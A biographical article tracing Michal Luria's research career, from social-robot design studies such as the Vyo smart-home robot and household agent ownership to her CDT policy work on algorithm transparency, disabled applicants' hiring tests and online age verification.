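# Michal Luria's career from human-computer interaction research to technology policy

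## Education, posts and research methods

Michal Luria is a design researcher who began by building and testing social robots and now studies consumer technology for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a policy nonprofit in Washington. She trained in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how those systems should be designed. Much of her work is in human-robot interaction (HRI), which examines how people respond to robots and work with them. She usually studies social agents, which are robots, voice assistants or chatbots that communicate with people through social cues such as speech, gaze or personality. This background is relevant to AI policy because some of the harms that worry regulators come from how a product interacts with its user as well as from the underlying model. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and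 Luria (2026) trace risks such as emotional dependence and loss of privacy partly to interface choices, including what the default settings share, what tone the chatbot takes and how easily a person can end the conversation. Robot designers make the same kind of choice when they decide whether a robot should have a face or greet people who enter the room.

### From Herzliya to Washington

Luria studied interactive communication at the Interdisciplinary Center Herzliya in Israel, now Reichman University, according to *Medieval Automata and Cathartic Objects* (Klein, 2019), the introduction to a podcast interview on the robotics site Robohub. She started robot research at the same school. Her publication list on the bibliography site CSAuthors, *Michal Luria*, begins with a 2015 paper on a "peripheral robotic conversation companion", and her 2016 and 2017 papers give the school's Media Innovation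 Lab as her address.

Luria then did her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Org's *Michal Luria*, an undated profile on a website of company organisation charts, lists her there from August 2016. A paper of May 2017 still gives her address as Herzliya, perhaps because researchers often keep the address of the place where they did the work. In July 2019 Klein introduced her as a doctoral candidate at the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute under Jodi Forlizzi and John Zimmerman. *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home* (2020), by Luria, Zheng and colleagues, lists all three at that institute. Forlizzi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) includes design research at Carnegie Mellon's Novum Design Center in 1996 and 1997, then research for new products at E-Lab, a Chicago company, and an assistant professorship at the institute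 from January 2000.

The only source for two industry jobs is Luria's profile on The Org. It lists Luria as a design researcher at iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, working on ideas for future homes with robots, and as a user-experience researcher at Facebook, working on Instagram. The profile gives no dates. Luria probably held both jobs, possibly as internships during the doctorate.

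The Org dates Luria's move to CDT to November 2021 and the end of the Carnegie Mellon post to December, but the doctoral thesis, on how social agents should handle ownership and relations between people, is dated 2022. Luria most likely took the job shortly before completing or depositing the thesis. CDT's own publications confirm the post only from October 2022, when Luria signed *This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022) as a research fellow.

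Luria appears to have been promoted from Research Fellow to Senior Research Fellow around the end of 2025. Her Tech Policy Press author page, *Michal Luria*, still listed the earlier title in late 2025, as did her Bluesky profile (Luria, 2025) that November. The Center for Democracy & Technology's staff page listed the new title by January 2026, and 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* also used it in May. The promotion may have come somewhat earlier, since people are slow to update their profiles.

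In the report by Joshi and colleagues, CDT describes itself as a nonpartisan nonprofit that has worked for civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age since 1994, with offices in Washington and Brussels. Its lawyers, policy analysts, technologists and researchers try to influence technology policy and product design on subjects including privacy, government surveillance, elections and AI.

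### The smart-home robot Vyo

Luria's main project in Israel was Vyo, a desktop robot for controlling the devices in a home. She designed it with Guy Hoffman, Benny Megidish and Oren Zuckerman of the Media Innovation Lab and Sung Park of the Korean company SK Telecom. Their 2016 paper, *Designing Vyo, a Robotic Smart Home Assistant*, starts from a disagreement about what a smart home should feel like. The computer scientist Mark Weiser had wanted domestic technology to be calm and disappear into the background. Critics answered that people lose their sense of control over a home that runs itself, and the HCI researcher Yvonne Rogers argued for technology that draws people in and makes them active.

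The team wanted some of both. They took five goals for the robot from earlier research and their own interviews: it should be engaging, unobtrusive, device-like, respectful and reassuring. Making it device-like went against the habit of giving home robots a human or animal form. In an earlier survey by other researchers, 79% of participants liked the idea of a home robot as a butler-like assistant and 71% as an appliance, while few wanted a friend.

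The designers developed the robot's shape and movement in parallel. Professional actors improvised scenes between a butler and a tenant, and the designers noticed that the "butlers" stayed alert whenever the tenant was near but drew little attention to themselves. This gave them the idea of replacing beeps and flashing lights with slight changes in the robot's idle movements. A professional puppet designer then worked out gestures on rough, hand-operated models.

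Before building the final version, the team showed such puppets to seven students. Each student rated three sizes of robot, 21, 25 and 33 centimetres tall, on a box with five sliders marked responsibility, attentiveness, politeness, professionalism and friendliness. They also guessed what various gestures meant and rated the gestures. The tallest robot scored highest on all five traits, so the team built the real one close to that size. Most participants scored one gesture higher on every trait, although the designers had expected trade-offs, with one gesture more polite and another more friendly. Luria and colleagues suspected that people had trouble telling the traits apart, which would also weaken the result on size.

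The finished robot resembles a microscope. A user switches on the heating by placing a small printed icon on the turntable at the robot's base, changes the temperature by sliding the icon, and turns the heating off by removing it. When the user places an icon, the robot bows and exposes a small screen on the back of its head, which the user looks down at as if through an eyepiece. The robot acts as a social agent when it is upright and facing the person, and as a tool when it is bowed. A nervous "breathing" movement means something needs attention but can wait.

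In 2017 Luria, Zuckerman and Hoffman, who had by then joined Cornell University, compared the robot Vyo with a voice-controlled speaker, a wall-mounted touchscreen and a phone app in *Comparing Social Robot, Screen and Voice Interfaces for Smart-Home Control*. They recruited 42 undergraduates from 19 countries, with an average age of 22, and each participant used all four interfaces, in varying order. The main task was to memorise words from a list on one wall and copy them onto a whiteboard on another, a stand-in for the distractions of domestic life. Five times in each round, a knock on the door interrupted the participants, and they had to carry out a chore such as turning on the dishwasher.

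After each round, participants rated usability and "flow" (absorbed, enjoyable involvement in an activity) on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers counted the words copied, and at the end they interviewed all the participants and asked for their favourites.

| | Robot | Voice speaker | Wall screen | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (mean, 1–7) | 5.40 | 4.95 | 4.82 | 4.65 |
| Usability (mean, 1–7) | 5.30 | 5.69 | 6.22 | 6.23 |
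| Words copied (mean) | 28.4 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| Chosen as most enjoyable | 68% | 25% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Chosen as most comfortable | 0% | 17% | 24% | 59% |
| Liked best | 38% | 34% | 16% | 12% |
| Liked least | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| State of the home easiest to recall | 61% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

The robot, Vyo, scored significantly higher on flow than either touchscreen, but not significantly higher than the speaker. Both touchscreens scored higher on usability than the robot and the speaker. Participants copied the most words with the wall screen, but only the difference from the robot was statistically significant. They found Vyo fun but slow, and about as many liked it least as liked it best.

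Luria and colleagues called the trade-off between flow and usability their strongest finding. The four interfaces ranked in exactly opposite order on the two scales. But the comparison covered only four interfaces, which also differed in how familiar they were, and the researchers did not measure familiarity. People may find an interface both easier and duller simply because they already know it.

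In interviews, participants were most critical of the speaker. They felt in control with the touchscreens, less so with the robot and least with the speaker. One compared giving it an order to "waiting for them to accept what you are saying". Another thought it would become "kind of your friend after a while" and found that a little scary, which is close to the concern Luria later raised about chatbots. A hidden operator chose the speaker's replies from recorded clips, so poor speech recognition cannot explain the unease.

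Most participants said they could most easily remember which devices were on after using the robot, and they credited the icons, which stayed in view and which they had handled themselves. Most found it hardest with the speaker. After every round, the researchers asked what was on and how warm the home was, but only to make participants try to remember. They did not check the answers for accuracy, so it is unknown whether participants were better informed with the robot or only felt that way.

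Luria and colleagues also acknowledged that novelty may have raised Vyo's scores for enjoyment, though the speaker was new to most people too and did less well. They wrote that only a long trial in people's homes could settle this question. They also acknowledged that the experiment could not separate the effect of the robot's physical icons from that of its expressive gestures.

### Three design methods

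The robot Vyo is an example of research through design, which means producing knowledge by making artefacts and studying them, not only by testing hypotheses. Participants in this kind of research handle an unfinished object. In the study with seven students, the researchers handed over the small icons without explanation and asked what they might be. They then explained in stages that the icons were for communicating with the robot and that each represented a device in the home. Some participants worked out from the turntable that the icons belonged on it, and others had to be told. Several said the icons were playful but easy to lose, an objection that a questionnaire about an imaginary robot would be unlikely to have produced.

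Luria has also promoted the approach among roboticists, whose field leans towards controlled experiments. CSAuthors lists a 2019 paper, *Championing Research Through Design in HRI*, and a 2021 conference contribution on the same subject. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists her as one of six organisers of a 2022 workshop on what robot researchers can learn from "designerly" knowledge.

In a user enactment, participants act out situations with simulated future technology and then discuss them with the researchers. A participant might pretend to come home to a laboratory furnished as a living room, ask a voice assistant about the evening, and hear it mention a medical appointment in front of an actor playing a flatmate. A researcher in the next room supplies the assistant's voice, much as the hidden operator did in the 2017 experiment. Researchers can use this method before the technology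 is built, and participants can discuss embarrassment they actually felt.

Speed dating is a design method named after the social event. Researchers show participants many short scenarios in quick succession to find out what they want and where they object. In 2020, Luria and colleagues asked, among other questions, whether an assistant shared by a household should have access to several people's information. To explore such a question, researchers might show a participant a sketch in which the assistant tells one partner what the other has bought as a birthday present, ask whether that is acceptable and why, and then move on to a scene in which the assistant takes sides in an argument. Comparing the scenes helps people find boundaries they could not have stated beforehand. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces*, by Ostrowski, Fu and colleagues, uses the term differently, for a study of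 families encountering voice interfaces together.

All three methods are good at revealing people's reactions, values and objections, and the reasons behind them. They suit technology that is not yet on sale and that designers can still change easily. They are poor at measuring how common a reaction is. A study of seven students can show that a gesture is confusing, but not what share of the public would be confused by it, and a larger group of volunteers from one university is not much better for that purpose.

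A session of an hour or two also cannot show long-term effects. Someone who finds a talking speaker creepy at first may stop noticing it within a month, or may come to depend on it. These gaps are serious for policy. A legislator who wants to know how many people grow attached to a chatbot needs a representative survey, and one who wants to know whether the attachment harms them needs a study that follows users for months. Design research is more useful earlier, when it can identify which product features those studies should examine.

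## Doctoral research on robots and conversational agents

At Carnegie Mellon, Luria applied these methods to a problem that came with smart speakers. A whole household talks to the device, but it typically uses one person's account and data. Luria's doctoral thesis, *Designing Interpersonal Intelligence and Ownership Models for Social Agents* (2022), and many of the studies that preceded it stem from the questions of how an agent should behave when it serves several people and whose agent it is.

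The studies came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at a time when people used voice assistants mainly to set timers, play music and ask about the weather. Participants judged imagined agents, represented by props, cartoons or hidden operators. Few had much experience of software that could hold a long conversation, so their comfort or discomfort is weak evidence of how people feel today. The conflicts of interest they described are less dated, because they arise from who shares a home and who controls the data.

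Much of this research was part of a project that Zimmerman ran with Aaron Steinfeld of the university's Robotics Institute, on a grant from the US National Science Foundation. In *When Robots Should and Should Not Act Like a Person*, Zimmerman and Steinfeld count more than 16 studies in the project. Luria led the work on homes and on ownership. Samantha Reig, another of Forlizzi's advisees, led studies of robots in shops, clinics and other services. Xiang Zhi Tan studied what happens when one robot hands a person over to another. Luria, Forlizzi and Jessica Hodgins also studied how the design of a robot's eyes affects people's impression of it.

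### Agents that change bodies

Most robots have one personality in one body, as people do, but software allows other arrangements. In re-embodiment, an agent moves its social presence (the identity and personality that people recognise) from one body or device to another. In co-embodiment, an agent moves into a body that already holds another agent.

*Robot Embodiment & Re-Embodiment*, a project poster by Zimmerman, Steinfeld and colleagues, gives the example of a hotel where a single agent could take a guest's booking by phone, collect the bags at the kerb, answer questions in the room and take an order at the bar. They also describe a difficulty that arises if the guest has a voice assistant at home that draws on their medical history to give better advice. If the guest talks to the same assistant through a speaker in the hotel room, it is unclear whether the hotel now has that history.

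Luria, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, explored such behaviour through user enactments. Eighteen participants acted out four situations.

| Situation | What the participant did | How the agents behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence office | Went to have a new licence photo taken | One agent per body; one agent changing bodies |
| Home and work | Checked on a situation at work from home | One agent changing bodies; one agent for everything |
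| Hospital | Came for a follow-up appointment and waited in a coffee shop for X-rays | One agent changing bodies |
| Self-driving car | Rode in the car and dealt with a home agent about chores | One agent per body; two agents in one body |

Participants were comfortable with agents that changed bodies. They found that this made a visit to a single service, such as the licence office, smoother and more efficient. They had doubts when a task needed expertise or concentration. They also struggled to make sense of two agents in one body, and some worried that a future with one agent for everything would be very boring.

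A program can gain a new skill the moment it moves to a new machine, so participants who doubted an agent's expertise were probably applying what they know about people, who need years to become experts. Zimmerman and Steinfeld later gave the example of an agent that checks in an airline passenger and then reappears as the co-pilot. Luria and colleagues found no simple preference either for or against agents that behave like humans. Luria later rejected humanlike design in chatbots, however.

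The finding on co-embodiment is weaker because participants encountered two agents in one body only in the car. Their discomfort may have come partly from the idea of a distracted driver, and the study cannot separate this from discomfort with co-embodiment itself.

Reig, Luria and colleagues (2020) followed this up in *Not Some Random Agent* by putting two people in front of one robot. They recruited 24 pairs of people who knew each other, aged 20 to 76. The robot had a cardboard body about five feet tall, a motorised base and a tablet for a head. Each agent had its own name, voice and profile picture, and the picture appeared on the screen whenever that agent took control.

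The researchers compared three arrangements that differed mainly in whose agent it was. In the first, the business had one agent that served everybody. In the second, the business assigned each customer a separate agent. In the third, customers brought their own "life agent", which they used everywhere and could move into the robot when they arrived. The pairs went through scenes in a clinic, a department store and a hotel. During a clinic visit for a flu shot, one participant's life agent reported that a package had arrived at home, and the other's reported a delayed flight. In the hotel, each personal agent searched for a restaurant for its own user, and the pair had to agree on one.

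Zimmerman and Steinfeld summed up the wider project in 2021 in *Human-Robot Collaboration with Distributed and Embodied Intelligence*. They reported that ownership had a "huge impact" on trust in robots that need personal information, and that people wanted to know whom an agent worked for. People did not want robots to recognise them, especially where human staff would not, but they minded less if they got useful personal service in return. Zimmerman and Steinfeld also concluded that a role requiring great expertise and high social status should always have its own robot, though reactions to staged scenes and storyboards are limited evidence for such a general rule.

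### Whose agent is it at home?

For the 2020 study of personal agents in the home, Luria and colleagues interviewed 18 Pittsburgh families, 54 people in all, with children aged 12 to 21. Eight designers had first written a few hundred one-line ideas for things an agent might do, sorted them into eight topics, including conflict, privacy and evasion, and turned them into 19 storyboards. The team tried to make the agent's behaviour neither obviously good nor obviously bad, so that families would argue about it. Other researchers using speed dating had sometimes drawn scenes of deliberately unacceptable behaviour, to confirm that people would object. An interviewer read the stories aloud in each family's home, spending three to five minutes on each story.

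In one difficult case from the study's introduction, a mother-in-law in the home asks the agent where her daughter-in-law is. The agent has the information and could answer, stall, change the subject or refuse.

If the agent belongs to the daughter-in-law, it should presumably protect her privacy. But refusing to answer suggests there is something to hide, and stalling mildly deceives a guest. If the agent belongs to the household, the daughter-in-law's partner also has a claim on it and may see no reason to withhold the answer from the guest. And if anyone who can speak to the device may use it, the mother-in-law has as much right to an answer as anyone else.

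Families wanted people who live in the home to have more access to information than outsiders, and several would tell close outsiders, such as visiting relatives, more than neighbours or service providers. One participant would let her mother-in-law find out "just enough" about when she was free, without seeing the whole calendar. But some participants described their in-laws more like distant outsiders, so an agent that relied only on family relationships would misjudge what to share in those homes.

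Participants disagreed about what the agent should do when two people wanted opposite things. Some wanted it to stay neutral, but most recognised that this would be hard once it dealt with personal matters. One adult disliked the idea of an agent keeping secrets, but also disliked the idea that it might hurt someone by revealing them. The discussion often moved on to ownership. "If it's your actual agent, it should be loyal to you," said one child, who did not know what should happen if it belonged to the family. A few participants thought that an agent in a bedroom should give priority to the room's occupant.

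Luria and colleagues suggested giving each person a separate agent, with several agents sharing one device if necessary. This would at least make clear whom each agent answers to. They cited the 2019 study as evidence that people felt comfortable with several agents in one device, but the project's poster and the 2020 follow-up both describe discomfort with co-embodiment, which weakens that support. Participants may have liked co-embodiment in general but disliked it in practice. Separate agents would not remove the conflict either, because the mother-in-law's agent would have to ask the daughter-in-law's agent, and somebody would still have to decide what that agent may say.

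Parents and children mostly agreed that parents should have more access, but older teenagers were more likely to want equal rights. Many parents felt that looking through a child's information would be invasive but admitted they would probably do it if they only had to ask the agent. Luria and colleagues concluded that the best design might limit parents' access, even though some parents wanted as much information as possible. They pointed to earlier research suggesting that children develop worse judgement if someone prevents every mistake.

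People also differed over how much an agent should say without being asked. One parent wanted parenting advice only on request, but expected an immediate warning if a teenager was drinking beer. Nobody wanted the agent to enforce a decision. Almost everyone wanted it to alert parents in an emergency, but one parent defined an emergency as a threat to life and another as "even an orange flag".

Participants reacted strongly against agents that watch or listen, but were comfortable with agents that read their emails, texts and search histories. Luria and colleagues did not treat these reactions as a guide to which technology is safer, citing research showing that people underestimate what some kinds of data, such as location, can reveal.

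The study had two main limits. Parents and children answered in front of each other, which may have kept some teenagers quiet, although the researchers reported that children often contradicted their parents. The researchers also asked families to set aside worries about the company behind the agent, but families brought up "Big Tech" anyway. Leaving the company out matters because it may have the most control over a household's data. Luria and colleagues acknowledged this and advised caution about their own proposals for agents that sense who is in the room and what is happening there, as long as companies hold the data.

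*Mine, Yours or Amazon's?* (Luria, 2020) is a short paper about agent ownership and affiliation. In the same year, Luria, Judeth Oden Choi, Rachel Gita Karp and the two advisers used performance to study agents that belong to one person. In 2022, Zimmerman and Steinfeld still listed "Who does the robot work for?" as an open issue, along with whether anyone can own a robot that is really a service. A smart speaker is both a product that the buyer owns and a service that exists only while someone provides it.

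Others have continued this work. Forlizzi lists a 2024 paper on which of an older adult's caregivers an AI agent should work for. *Futuring Social Assemblages*, a design study with 24 participants, found that social AI can harm the privacy of people who didn't choose to use it but are drawn into someone else's interactions with it. The mother-in-law's question is a small example of this problem.

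### A chatbot, automata, breakable objects and letters

Luria also worked on agents outside the home and on projects with less obvious practical uses. *It Takes a Village* (2020) is about an adaptive chatbot, one whose behaviour changes over time, in an online gaming community. CSAuthors lists two related papers, one on chatbots as community members and one, which Luria wrote with Seering, Forlizzi and Zimmerman, on chatbots that a community owns. This work extends the ownership question from a family of four to an online community whose members may never have met. A questionnaire about whether members would welcome a chatbot cannot show what they do with one as a group, for instance whether they tease it, ignore it or treat it as theirs.

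For *Medieval Robots* (2020), Luria drew on mechanical figures from the Middle Ages. Klein said the aim was to test how historical automata could inform modern robotics. People answering a questionnaire about robots are likely to think of the ones they already know, which mostly clean, carry or assist. A robot based on an older model gives them something else to react to and can reveal an assumption that robots should be useful, though their reactions do not show that they would want to live with one.

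*Destruction, Catharsis, and Emotional Release in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), written with Sheriff, Boo, Forlizzi and Zoran, dealt with objects for people to hit or break as an emotional release. Designers usually want a social robot to be pleasant, so this reverses a basic assumption of the field. Someone may say on a form that hitting a machine is harmless and then hesitate with the object in front of them, or the reverse. Such reactions are useful evidence of how people regard robots. Researchers would have to measure people's moods and behaviour afterwards to find out whether the release does them any good.

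*Letters from the Future* (2022) used fiction to explore ethical dilemmas in the design of social agents. Most people filling in a form will agree that an agent should be honest and respect privacy. A story can put these principles in conflict, for example when a teenager asks an agent to lie to their parents about studying. The reader then has to choose, and may discover which principle matters more. The weakness of this method is that the writer controls the story, so a letter that makes the agent sinister will produce different answers from one that makes it kind.

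### The dispute over design research

Robot researchers were the natural audience for the re-embodiment study, but Luria and the two advisers shared it with HCI and design researchers, who were more familiar with the method. *Championing Research Through Design in HRI* (Luria, Zimmerman and Forlizzi, 2019) argued that the robotics community should also accept this kind of work as a valid contribution.

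Luria and colleagues' main complaint was that most design papers in HRI described creating a robot for a particular task and testing whether it succeeded. This can show how to make a robot well, but not whether it was the right thing to make. Researchers also tend to copy features of earlier solutions, even where they no longer fit. Their example was Whisper, a wearable phone of the 1990s that let the user take a call by putting a fingertip in one ear. Its inventors wrongly assumed that nobody would want to walk down the street apparently talking to themselves.

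The example shows that good engineering can rest on a false belief about people. The mistake became clear over time, but a design study might not have revealed it, because people in the 1990s might well have told a researcher that they would be embarrassed.

Luria and colleagues said they used user enactments to explore interactions that did not exist yet, where there were too many possible contexts and designs to test. They were not trying to isolate causes or cover every possibility. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter can find out why something happened by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, and another laboratory can repeat the test. User enactments do not offer these advantages. Luria and colleagues acknowledged that their method was subjective, unstructured and uncontrolled, that it required frequent design judgements, and that a reviewer who treated it as a user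 study would find "plenty of methodology gaps".

The car scene shows that each side is partly right. A controlled experiment would have tested co-embodiment in all four situations, so it could have separated discomfort with shared bodies from discomfort with a distracted driver. But to design that experiment, researchers would first have had to suspect that shared bodies and concentration mattered, and the enactments suggested that they did.

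The Carnegie Mellon group used experiments as well. In a study presented on the same poster as the re-embodiment work, 48 people solved puzzles in a simulated escape room with help from a robot, a tablet or a voice. The agent gave seven clues, of which five were helpful for some participants and only two for the others. Participants were less willing to take suggestions from the robot than from the tablet or the voice. An experiment suited this question because the team already knew it wanted to vary the agent's form and the number of helpful clues.

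The follow-up with pairs of participants was something of a compromise between user enactments and an experiment. Reig and colleagues arranged three kinds of agent and three settings in a grid resembling an experimental design, and the same researcher operated the robot from a script throughout. The main HRI conference published the study in 2020, and Forlizzi's CV lists a best-paper nomination for it. The field was evidently open to user enactments by then, at least when they had some of the structure of an experiment.

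Design research has since become more established in HRI. Luria helped organise workshops on it and co-wrote a chapter on user enactments for a 2024 book about designing interactions with robots. *Eliciting New Perspectives in RtD Studies through Annotated Portfolios* (2024) cites the 2019 paper among a growing body of work on design knowledge in the field. According to *Plant-Inspired Robot Design Metaphors for Ambient HRI* (2026), research through design has emerged within HRI as a way to question the field's dominant assumptions.

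Stating the results so that other designers can use them is now the harder problem. *Material Driven HRI Design* (2026) takes up a criticism by Lupetti and colleagues that user studies often lead to "very specific robots" for "very specific problems". They want designers to formulate ideas that are more general than one robot and more concrete than a theory. Re-embodiment is such an idea because a designer can apply it to a hotel, a hospital or a car without copying the robots from the 2019 study.

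## Policy research at the Center for Democracy and Technology

At CDT, Luria applied design methods to existing products and laws under debate. She made the case for this approach in an essay for Tech Policy Press, *The Hidden Value of Prototyping for Policy Making in Tech and Beyond*. She argued that designers and policymakers both try to change the current state of things into a preferred one, and that prototypes help people think concretely about hypothetical proposals.

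The WashingTech Podcast (2022) made a related complaint in its introduction to an interview with Luria that October. It said that one-size-fits-all research could no longer deal with content moderation or users' differing preferences, and that researchers like Luria were beginning to understand how designers and policymakers should account for complex human behaviour.

The approach's weakness is that a prototype shows only one version of a policy, so people may object to details that a company or lawmaker could easily change.

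### Explaining recommendation algorithms to users

By July 2021, 88 technology companies were publishing transparency reports, mostly about government demands for user data and their own removal of posts. The reports disclosed very little about the algorithms that determine what appears in a person's feed. Companies worried that spammers would exploit the details and competitors would copy them, and some admitted they did not fully understand their own systems. Campaigners and governments wanted more disclosure, but it was unclear what ordinary users would find useful.

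For *This is Transparency to Me*, Luria recruited 30 social media users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She used co-design, in which a product's future users help design it. In a video session of up to 75 minutes, participants opened the platform they used most and described what they saw. They then sorted cards by how much they wanted to know the answer to the question on each, such as who benefits from automated feeds. They also sketched their own reports and commented on extracts from real privacy policies.

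Participants most wanted to know what personal data the platform collected and inferred about them, what they could change, and what data moved between the platform and other companies. They had little interest in technical details or in the algorithm's goals, because they assumed the goal was to make money. They disliked vague or flattering language. One found it disingenuous for a platform to say it was "committed" to showing relevant content when it was actually explaining why it gathered data. They much preferred concrete examples, such as a sentence saying that someone who searches for mountain bikes may later see advertisements for sports equipment.

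With help from Caroline Sinders, Luria turned these ideas into four prototypes of a report from an imaginary platform. One used large numbers and a bubble chart to summarise the user's data and activity, in the style of Spotify Wrapped. Another let the user click on a topic to see what the platform had inferred and from what information. A "plug and play" screen let people change details about themselves and see how the recommended content changed. The last showed which kinds of data came from or went to other companies, with controls for limiting what the platform shared.

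Sixteen of the 30 participants came back to try the prototypes. They liked the graphics and controls most, and tended to skip a written explanation of the algorithm to get to the interactive part. Some saw no use for a count of their own posts, and one said it made them feel monitored. Luria recommended that platforms publish a separate report for users that is visual, interactive and, where resources allow, personalized, and that states plainly what users cannot change.

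Thirty interviews are enough to show that common wording in privacy policies annoys people and that some information doesn't interest them, but they are weaker evidence for which format is best. Twenty-five of the participants had at least a college degree, and on average they rated their attitude to technology at 5.6 out of 7. People who are less comfortable with computers might prefer a page of plain text. Luria described the findings as a starting point and said the prototypes were not templates.

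The larger problem is that a report can feel transparent without being accurate. One participant praised the plug-and-play screen for giving access to "the actual variables used", but the platform did not exist. Luria noted that real recommendation algorithms are often too complex to link one piece of data to one result. Another participant said they would feel safer on a platform that published such a report. A company could win that trust without collecting less data, so a regulator would still have to check whether the report was true.

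The opening exercise also moved the discussion, by design, from whether platforms should use these algorithms at all to how they should report on them, so reading the results as consent to the data collection would be a mistake. A version of the study appeared in 2023 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) as *Co-Design Perspectives on Algorithm Transparency Reporting*.

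### Disabled workers and digitised hiring tests

Companies that sell automated hiring tests say they help employers find suitable applicants and can reduce bias. Disability advocates fear that the tests screen people out for reasons unrelated to the job. In 2023, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, suggested that 83% of employers used some kind of automated tool in hiring, though that figure covers much more than tests.

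For *Screened Out* (2024), Luria, Matthew Scherer, Dhanaraj Thakur, Ariana Aboulafia, Henry Claypool and Wilneida Negrón asked disabled people to take such tests and then interviewed them. A recruitment company helped them find 17 participants aged 18 to 59. Eleven did hourly work or were likely to seek it, and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, each participant attempted seven or eight tests in two sittings of up to two hours, followed by a one-hour interview. They took the tests on practice websites for job seekers so they could see their scores, which employers generally don't reveal.

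| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game | Pop bubbles containing sums that match a target number before they disappear | 7 of 17 could not complete it; 9 scored below the 5th percentile |
| Attention game | Say which way the middle object in a row of seven is facing, 85 times at speed | Only 1 of the participants with vision disabilities completed it |
| Emotion test | Name the emotion in each of 40 photographs within three minutes | 15 completed it; average accuracy was 31.2 out of 100 |
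| Situational judgement | Choose the best and worst of four responses to each of 18 problems at work | Of 7 participants with cognitive disabilities, 1 could not complete it and 3 scored below the 10th percentile |
| Video interview | Record answers to nine questions while AI classifies facial expressions | 14 completed it; the software labelled 40% of expressions neutral, 18% angry and 17% surprised |

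Nine participants could not complete at least one test because of their disability, and seven of the others scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. Most of the blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud, could not interpret the tests. One blind participant got through a game about inflating balloons by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, which few applicants would know how to do.

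Participants also doubted that the tests measured anything useful. An autistic participant explained that many autistic people use social context to work out how someone feels, and a photograph of a face removes that context. A participant with a brain injury who scored in the fourth percentile on one game pointed out that they take depositions and argue motions in court. In the video interview, the software labelled only two recorded answers "happy", both from a person whose other seven answers it labelled "disgust".

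The tests may also undermine a legal protection. US employers cannot legally ask about a disability before making a conditional job offer, but most participants thought that their performance or a request for adjustments would reveal their disability.

Luria and colleagues recommended that employers first consider whether they need a test. If they do, they should make sure it follows accessibility guidelines and ask people with a wide range of disabilities to try it. Employers should tell applicants how they will use the results, keep people involved in decisions, and treat scores as extra information instead of using them to reject applicants. The researchers called this harm reduction because many participants believed some tests could not be fixed.

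The sample is large enough to support the advice on accessibility, because one blind applicant is enough to show that a screen reader cannot interpret a test, and the employer should fix that problem however many blind people apply. The wider claim that the tests discriminate needs more evidence, since nobody without a disability took them in the study. The percentile scores compare participants with other users of practice websites, who may be unusually well prepared. Luria and colleagues acknowledged that they had no facial-expression results for non-disabled people, whom the software might also have rated as angry. They also could not confirm that employers use exactly the same tests.

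The advice to keep people involved is based mainly on what participants wanted. The study did not compare the tests with human interviewers, who can also be prejudiced. Luria and colleagues cited research showing that people defer to algorithms even when the algorithms are wrong, so they also asked employers to set rules on how much weight to give a score.

Press coverage made the findings sound firmer than they were. NBC New York reported that the study "found that" most of the tests were discriminatory, but the heading it took this wording from begins "Participants felt that". The researchers were partly responsible, because another heading states as fact that the tests disadvantage disabled workers. Luria, Scherer, Aboulafia and Thakur later presented the research at CHI, the leading HCI conference, in *Disqualified by Disability* (2026).

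### Families and online age checks

By August 2025, 13 US states had approved laws restricting minors' access to social media, according to Route Fifty's *How parents and teens feel about state efforts to regulate social media* (2025). Many lawmakers blamed the platforms for harming children's mental health and schoolwork. But a platform that treats children differently has to identify which users are children, and checking ages can affect every user's privacy.

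Luria worked on this dispute with Aliya Bhatia, a policy analyst at CDT. *The Kids Are Online* (Luria and Bhatia, 2025) summarises a symposium that CDT held in September 2024 for 23 academics, campaigners and representatives of US government agencies. The symposium followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it. Participants discussed how children access platforms, what content they see, how they communicate with others, and how platform design influences them.

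The participants agreed that children can easily lie about their date of birth, but they saw problems with stricter checks. Some people have no official ID, and software that estimates age from a face can be less accurate for people of colour and some disabled people. Participants favoured adjustable content filters and safer default settings, such as private accounts. They also wanted researchers to have access to platform data, because there was little evidence on whether existing safety features worked.

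Luria and Bhatia then presented the policy proposals to 45 teens and parents across the United States. As Luria (2025) explained on Bluesky, they used speed dating to test scenarios then under debate in policy circles. They turned 15 measures from bills into illustrated stories, which participants discussed. One story showed a family taking selfies so that an app could estimate their ages. In another, a parent had to approve each new contact before a teenager could exchange messages with that person.

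CDT published the results on age verification in August 2025. Participants worried about the security of ID documents and photographs, and doubted that software could tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Bhatia and Luria (2026) reported in *Congress' Child Safety Bills Sound Good. Families Suggest They Won't Work* that one teenager would assume an app asking for a selfie was a scam. Families preferred to have a parent confirm the child's age and approve new apps, and the researchers recommended that lawmakers consider this approach.

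AVPA (2025), the trade association for companies that sell age checks, objected that participants had not heard about newer safeguards. A digital ID can confirm that someone is over a certain age without revealing their date of birth, and software can check some documents without the data leaving the user's phone. AVPA also argued that a platform with a legal duty to keep children from certain content cannot rely on optional parental settings, because a child may pester a parent into changing the child's listed age.

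AVPA's members would profit from wider use of age checks, but the point about safeguards is good. Participants may have rejected a cruder system than the one a law would require. But someone installing an app sees a request for an ID and may never learn what happens to the data. Researchers could settle this by explaining the safeguards to half the participants and comparing reactions.

The association's reply to the doubts about face scans is less convincing. It cited an average error of 1.1 years for people aged 13 to 17, but with that average, the software would still estimate some 14-year-olds to be 16.

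*Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested age checks on a larger group of 1,635 adults. When they only had to tick a box to see R-rated content, 99% completed the check, compared with about a quarter when they had to show government ID. This supports the families' concern about ID, although adults seeking R-rated films or videos are a different group from teenagers joining a social network.

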